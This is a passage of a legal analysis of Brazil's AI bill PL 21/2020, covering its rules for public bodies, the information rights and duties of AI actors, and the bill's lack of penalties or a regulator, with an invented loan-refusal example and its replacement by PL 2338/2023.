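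The comparison with article 173 is imperfect, because that article concerns a state that trades in a market, whereas most public uses of AI would be in services such as welfare, policing and schools. This difference makes it harder to defend equal rules for companies and public services, since people who distrust a bank's scoring system can try another bank but can't take a rejected benefit claim to another agency.

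Data Privacy Brasil based its objection on this imbalance. The organisation welcomed the inclusion of public bodies in the bill, but argued that the state's power over citizens called for stricter transparency, above all in essential services. It cited article 37 of the Constitution, which requires public administration to act openly. In its view, a public body violates that requirement if it uses a system that nobody can audit or that citizens cannot understand. It also argued that trade secrets should not prevent an audit once the state has adopted a system.

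Bismarck's text gives critics of the state more to rely on than article 11 alone suggests. The rights in article 7 expressly apply to AI systems used in the public sector. Article 6 preserves principles found elsewhere in Brazilian law, and an ordinary statute could not release public bodies from article 37 of the Constitution anyway. In practice, a public agency would have had more obligations than a company.

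Article 7 makes the right to information about a system's criteria subject to commercial and industrial secrecy, with no exception for the state. A benefits agency could therefore refuse to explain a decision by citing its supplier's secrets, and the claimant would have to look outside the bill for a way to challenge the refusal. Data Privacy Brasil identified this problem and proposed a partial solution, a duty to explain public bodies' automated decisions. But it suggested no change to article 7, and none of its proposed new articles would override secrecy.

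### Does article 12 oblige the state to adopt AI?

Article 12 of the original text says that public authorities "shall facilitate the adoption" of AI, "aiming at efficiency and the reduction of costs". Krost read this as a duty to adopt AI systems in public administration and services, but the wording supports Salomão and colleagues, who read it as a duty to facilitate their adoption. A town could therefore keep processing building permits by hand without breaking the article, but it would probably break it by banning AI from all its offices.

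The aims of efficiency and lower costs drew more criticism than the verb. Krost pointed out that efficiency is already a constitutional principle of public administration, alongside legality, impersonality, morality and publicity. He saw no need to restate the wish to save money, and feared that doing so would give balanced accounts the same importance as the common good. Data Privacy Brasil also argued that efficiency and lower costs should not be the only aims, because people might lose trust in the authorities.

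The second paragraph of Article 12 requires public authorities to provide strategic management and guidance on the "transparent and ethical" use of AI in the public sector. This is the strongest evidence in the bill that Bismarck did not want savings to override every other concern. However, the article makes efficiency and savings the purpose of adopting AI, while transparency and ethics are subjects for guidance. An agency that used AI to reject claims faster and more cheaply would serve that purpose even if more of the rejections were wrong. A judge could resist that reading by citing Article 5, which lists better public services among the bill's objectives.

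Krost also saw a contradiction between this paragraph and article 11, since it calls for transparency and ethics from the state alone. That seems overstated, because the principles in article 6 also cover private actors, as he acknowledged, and guidance for civil servants does not exempt companies.

### A separate chapter for public use

Data Privacy Brasil wanted a whole chapter on the state's use of AI, following the example of the Marco Civil. That law requires public bodies' internet applications to be accessible to people of all abilities and easy to use, standards that Bismarck did not carry over. The organisation's redraft restored the accessibility requirement and allowed public bodies to develop or operate AI only if they:

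- published clear information about a system's purpose, working and safeguards, and answered requests for it;
- prepared an AI impact report before the service began;
- trained the staff who would use the system, including on prejudice and social context;
- made automated decisions explainable to the people concerned;
- audited the system for proper functioning, discrimination and ethical use.

Public deliberation open to all interested parties would have to come first. The organisation considered this especially important before the state bought a system from a private supplier.

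These conditions would have given officials far more definite tasks than articles 11 and 12. They would also have applied to every public use of AI, whereas the organisation proposed compulsory impact reports for private systems only when the risk was high. It argued that transparency is useful even for low-risk public systems because it lets people check whether a system delivers the promised gains. That is a good reason to publish results, but a weak reason to hold a public deliberation before a library installs a program to sort its catalogue. Bismarck's definition of AI covers so much ordinary software that the burden could have been heavy, especially for small municipalities. Limiting the strictest conditions to systems that affect people's rights, such as those used in welfare, policing or school admissions, would have answered most of the organisation's concerns with a lighter burden.

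## Rights and duties without a regulator or penalties

Articles 7 to 9 of Bismarck's text moved from principles to rules that a person could use against a company or public body. People affected by an AI system could ask how it worked, AI actors had to answer, and anyone they ignored could go to court. Commentators disagreed about how much legal force the text had without a regulator or penalties.

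### The right to information, and to sue

Under article 7, which Data Privacy Brasil reproduced in full, interested parties have the right to:

1. know which institution is responsible for the AI system;
2. obtain clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures of the system that affect them adversely, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy;
3. obtain clear and complete information about the system's use of their sensitive data, a category of the LGPD that includes health, religion, race and biometrics.

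They can make a request at any time to the responsible institution or to another AI actor, depending on its functions. The article sets no deadline for the answer.

These are all rights to information. Article 7 would not let anyone demand a correction, a new decision or a human decision-maker. For that, Bismarck relied on the right to a review in article 20 of the LGPD, which he expressly left intact but which covers only fully automated decisions. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (Silva, Rodrigues, Roman and colleagues, 2022), a submission to the Senate from the research institute IRIS, cited a study which found that Brazilian public bodies often use automated tools to support their decisions, but that the tools usually cannot be said to decide alone. If article 20 is read literally, people could therefore almost never use the right to a review.

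Article 7 has no such limit, so it would add to Brazilian law by covering a credit score that a bank employee only consults before deciding. It would also add coverage for a bakery that applies for a business loan, since the LGPD protects only natural persons.

Article 8 allows interested parties to defend their rights in court, individually or collectively, using the procedures in existing legislation. Its wording is almost identical to that of article 22 of the LGPD. Krost took these procedures to mean well-established tools such as the public civil action, through which prosecutors and associations can sue on behalf of a group. The article adds little because the Constitution already guarantees access to the courts, but it confirms that Bismarck meant judges to enforce these rights.

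### The six duties of article 9

Article 9 requires AI actors to:

1. disclose publicly the institution responsible for establishing the system;
2. provide the information about criteria and procedures described in article 7, again subject to secrecy;
3. ensure that the data the system uses comply with the LGPD;
4. deploy a system only after an adequate assessment of its objectives, benefits and risks at each phase and, if they are responsible for establishing it, end it if human control is no longer possible;
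5. answer, as the law provides, for decisions made by the system;
6. protect systems continuously against cybersecurity threats.

The bill's first, fourth, fifth and sixth duties closely match the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a 2018 civil society declaration. Both texts use nearly the same words to require the termination of a system that humans can no longer control. The OECD was therefore probably not the main source for the duties.

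The assessment before deployment is potentially the most useful of the duties, because it applies before anyone is harmed. But Bismarck did not require AI actors to write the assessment down, publish it or show it to anyone. A company could make a cursory assessment and call it adequate, and a judge would normally consider whether it was adequate only after something had gone wrong. Data Privacy Brasil proposed that for high-risk systems the assessment should be an AI impact report, which AI actors would prepare with the people affected. Its redraft does not define high risk, but the organisation's note quotes a definition from the government's AI strategy that covers uses that may significantly affect individuals, such as life-or-death decisions in health care and the surveillance of public spaces.

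The duty to end an uncontrollable system is narrow. It falls only on whoever is "responsible for establishing" the system, a phrase the bill does not define, and it depends on loss of control, not on harm. A lender could keep running a scoring model that treats applicants unfairly as long as its staff could still change it or switch it off. An operator who has lost control may also be unable to shut the system down. The bill would have been more useful if it had required AI actors to build in a reliable way of stopping a system and to test it. At most, a judge could infer such a requirement from the principle of security.

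A final paragraph makes development and operation actors responsible for AI systems according to their functions, but only "for the purposes of item VI", the cybersecurity duty. The paragraph would fit better with item V, on answering for a system's decisions, so the reference to item VI may be a drafting error. As written, the bill does not specify how a developer and an operator should share liability for a bad decision.

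Article 16 would have given AI actors only 30 days after publication before the law took effect, with no transition for systems already in use. Krost questioned this period because the law would affect existing situations as well as new ones. He also pointed out that the bill never mentions foreign companies, and asked whether Bismarck meant to treat them like Brazilian ones or had forgotten them.

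### AI impact reports on request

The bill defines the AI impact report in article 2 but uses it only in article 13. There, federal, state and municipal authorities "may request" that AI actors publish such reports, if the authorities justify the need. They may also recommend standards and good practices. The bill does not require AI actors to prepare a report before an authority asks for one. It is unclear whether they could refuse, because "request" (*solicitar*) is a mild verb for a legal order and the bill sets no consequence for refusing.

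Salomão and colleagues asked when authorities could demand a report and what it would have to contain. They feared that uncertainty about what the law allowed would deter companies from innovating and leave the courts to decide. Data Privacy Brasil likewise objected that article 13 sets no process, deadlines, contents or method, and said that Brazil's experience with the LGPD's impact report had shown the uncertainty this causes. It described a Canadian government tool as one alternative. Departments complete an assessment when they design a project and again before they use the system, and then publish it. They must state, among other things, where the data come from, whether the system replaces a human decision, and whether outsiders can audit it.

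Krost thought this supervisory task fitted badly with article 11, which puts public authorities under the same rules as private actors. As with the guidance under article 12, the bill does not specify which level of government is responsible. Any of Brazil's more than 5,500 municipalities could request a report from the same company, or all of them could leave the task to others.

### An illustration: the refused loan

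In this invented case, Bismarck's text is law and the LGPD is fully in force. Ana applies for a personal loan on her bank's website, and an automated system built by a software company refuses her within seconds. She writes to the bank to ask what criteria the system used, but weeks pass without an answer.

Ana is an interested party, and the refusal affects her adversely, so article 7 entitles her to the criteria and procedures. The bank is an operation actor and has breached its matching duty under article 9. It cannot rely on secrecy if it has not replied. But the bill sets no deadline, so the bank could say it is still working on an answer, and Ana would have to argue that it has taken unreasonably long. She could also write to the software company, which might reply that explaining loan decisions is the bank's function. Her right to information about sensitive data would not help much,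 because income and payment history are not sensitive data under the LGPD.

Ana's best option would be the LGPD. No employee took part in the decision, so under article 20 she can ask for a review as well as an explanation. If the bank ignores her again, she can complain to the data protection authority, which can order it to comply and impose fines. She therefore has a regulator to turn to, but under the 2018 law rather than the bill. Article 20 would probably not apply if an employee had looked at the score and made the final decision, and it would not apply if her company had been the borrower. Those are the cases in which article 7 of the bill gives her a right she did not already have, and no agency would be responsible for enforcing it.

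She would then have to sue, as article 8 allows. A judge could order the bank to disclose the criteria and, under ordinary civil procedure, set a daily fine until it obeyed. This would put real pressure on the bank, but only after Ana had found the time and money for a lawsuit. An association could spare her the effort by suing on behalf of all the bank's rejected applicants, if it knew there was a pattern.

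Compensation would be harder to obtain. Under Article 9, the bank answers for the system's decisions only "as the law provides", so the existing rules would apply. Krost listed the main ones, including the Civil Code's articles on unlawful acts and the strict liability of suppliers under the Consumer Protection Code. Under strict liability, Ana would not have to prove that the bank was at fault, but she would still have to show that she had suffered harm and that the system had caused it. The refusal may have been sound, and she cannot tell without the information the bank is withholding. Any claim for distress would also be uncertain. Silva and colleagues expected courts to find it hard to decide when AI had caused compensable moral damage, as they already did in cases about leaked personal data.

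Soon after the bank failed to reply, a regulator could have set a deadline, examined any claim of secrecy, and asked for the impact report to see whether other applicants had the same problem. The prospect of a fine would have given the bank a reason to answer the first letter. Under Bismarck's text, a bank that expects few customers to sue might find it cheaper to ignore requests until a judge orders it to comply.

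### Was the text binding?

Salomão and colleagues argued that the bill was a legal norm because it had the four features that legal theory commonly attributes to one: it is abstract, it applies generally, it imposes the will of the state, and the state can compel people to obey it. They found these features above all in the duties of article 9, and considered even the principles of article 6 mandatory. This agrees with Bismarck's own claim in the justification. They also distinguished compulsion from punishment. A judge who orders Ana's bank to answer is compelling it, whereas a fine for having failed to answer would be a punishment, and the bill contains no punishments.

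They regarded this as a serious gap and contrasted it with article 71 of the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. For companies, the maximum was the higher of two amounts:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using a prohibited AI practice, or breaking the data rules for high-risk systems | €30 million | 6% |
| Breaking any other requirement | €20 million | 4% |
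| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €10 million | 2% |

The European proposal had much stronger enforcement, but it would not have directly solved Ana's problem, because it gave the people affected by AI systems no general right to an explanation. It did impose detailed requirements on high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. Bismarck's bill gave affected people a right to information but set no fine for violating it.

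Bismarck borrowed freely from two Brazilian laws, the LGPD and the Marco Civil, but left out their penalties. The LGPD allows fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement, and the Marco Civil allows up to 10% of revenue for some breaches. Salomão and colleagues excused his lack of detail because he had no foreign bill to copy in February 2020, but that does not explain the missing penalties, since he had these Brazilian models. He had a better excuse for not creating a regulator, because only the president can propose bills that create federal agencies under the Constitution. President Michel Temer had vetoed the LGPD's original provisions on a data protection authority for that reason in 2018.

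Data Privacy Brasil was more sceptical of the bill's force. It thought the bill, though a statute in form, relied so heavily on principles that it weakened the state's power to compel anyone. It drew on the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who defined principles as commands to achieve something as far as possible, which people can satisfy to varying degrees. The organisation called for combining principles with strict commands and sanctions, which it thought had also proved insufficient on their own. Its proposed amendments would have made the duties more precise, but they contain no penalties either, and it had no comments on articles 7 and 8.

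Krost feared that the bill might become a merely programmatic norm, but his concern was with the foundations in article 4. He described article 9 as imposing obligations. His view is therefore closer to that of Salomão and colleagues than it first appears, since much of the disagreement comes from looking at different articles. A judge could do little with "respect for labour rights" alone, but could easily decide whether a bank had disclosed its criteria. Salomão and colleagues have the better argument on the wording of articles 7 and 9. The text was binding, but it left enforcement to people with the means to sue.

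### What the Chamber changed in 2021

The version that the Chamber approved on 29 September 2021 was weaker in this respect because the Chamber had removed the lists of rights and duties. The new title no longer mentioned either.

A principle of transparency replaced article 7. It refers to a right to information on only three points: that a person is communicating with an AI system, such as a chatbot; who operates the system; and the general criteria that guide it. The last applies only where there may be a significant risk to fundamental rights, and remains subject to secrecy. Ana could have learned in general terms how the bank's system worked if a judge agreed that a loan refusal posed such a risk. Silva and colleagues called these provisions a step backwards from the LGPD. But the LGPD would have remained in force, so people not covered by its article 20 would have lost the most.

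The approved text also dropped the duties in article 9, including the assessment before deployment and the duty to end an uncontrollable system. Under its article 8, as published by the Câmara dos Deputados, sectoral bodies would instead have to "establish rights, duties and responsibilities" under federal regulations. They would also monitor how AI actors managed risk, and in high-risk cases an authority could require information about safety measures. Bismarck's text had given no identifiable body a supervisory role. But people would have had to wait for the sectoral bodies to write the rules, and the approved text still contained no fines. Companies might also have challenged the new duties in court, since under the Constitution only a law can oblige people to act.

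The Chamber made fault the default test for liability in future rules, with exceptions for consumers and for harm caused by public services. As a consumer, Ana would not have had to prove fault, but she could have recovered damages from each company only for its contribution to the harm.

Bismarck's text defined the principle of non-discrimination as the "impossibility" of using systems for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes, which in Brazilian legal drafting amounts to a ban. The Chamber weakened this to "mitigation of the possibility" of such use. A company could then argue that it had made an effort, even if someone had deliberately used its system to discriminate. Silva and colleagues warned that the new wording left room for discrimination without liability, and that it conflicted with the Constitution and with an inter-American convention against racism that Brazil had recently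 ratified. The Chamber also added a principle on bias, which Bismarck's text had barely addressed, but only as a recommendation that AI actors try to identify and reduce it.

### The Senate's replacement

In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a substitute for the Chamber's version of PL 21/2020 and two other AI bills. The commission heard 54 speakers at its public hearings and received 103 written submissions, according to *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Gomes, 2024), a report by the senator responsible for reviewing the bills. The commission finished in December 2022 with a report of more than 900 pages. Pacheco introduced its draft, with some changes, as PL 2338/2023.

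The Senate passed that bill on 10 December 2024. Digital Policy Alert records that PL 21/2020 ended the same day because another bill now covered its subject. The version of PL 21/2020 then before the Senate was the 2021 text, and Bismarck's articles 7 and 9 had been out of consideration for more than three years.

PL 2338/2023 fills most of the gaps in Ana's case. According to Gomes's summary, the 45 articles of the version Pacheco introduced include rights for affected people and stricter rules for high-risk systems. AI actors would have to report serious incidents to a competent authority, which could impose administrative sanctions. The bill would also create a public database of high-risk AI, and it would take effect after one year instead of 30 days. The version the Senate passed would have the data protection authority coordinate the sectoral regulators. It would allow fines of up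 to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement, the same ceiling as in the LGPD.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where it has stalled. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still drafting his report on the bill, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Motta also wanted to talk first to the Senate, which has to consider any changes the Chamber makes (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the Chamber had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 others attached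 to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No vote had been reported by early December 2026.
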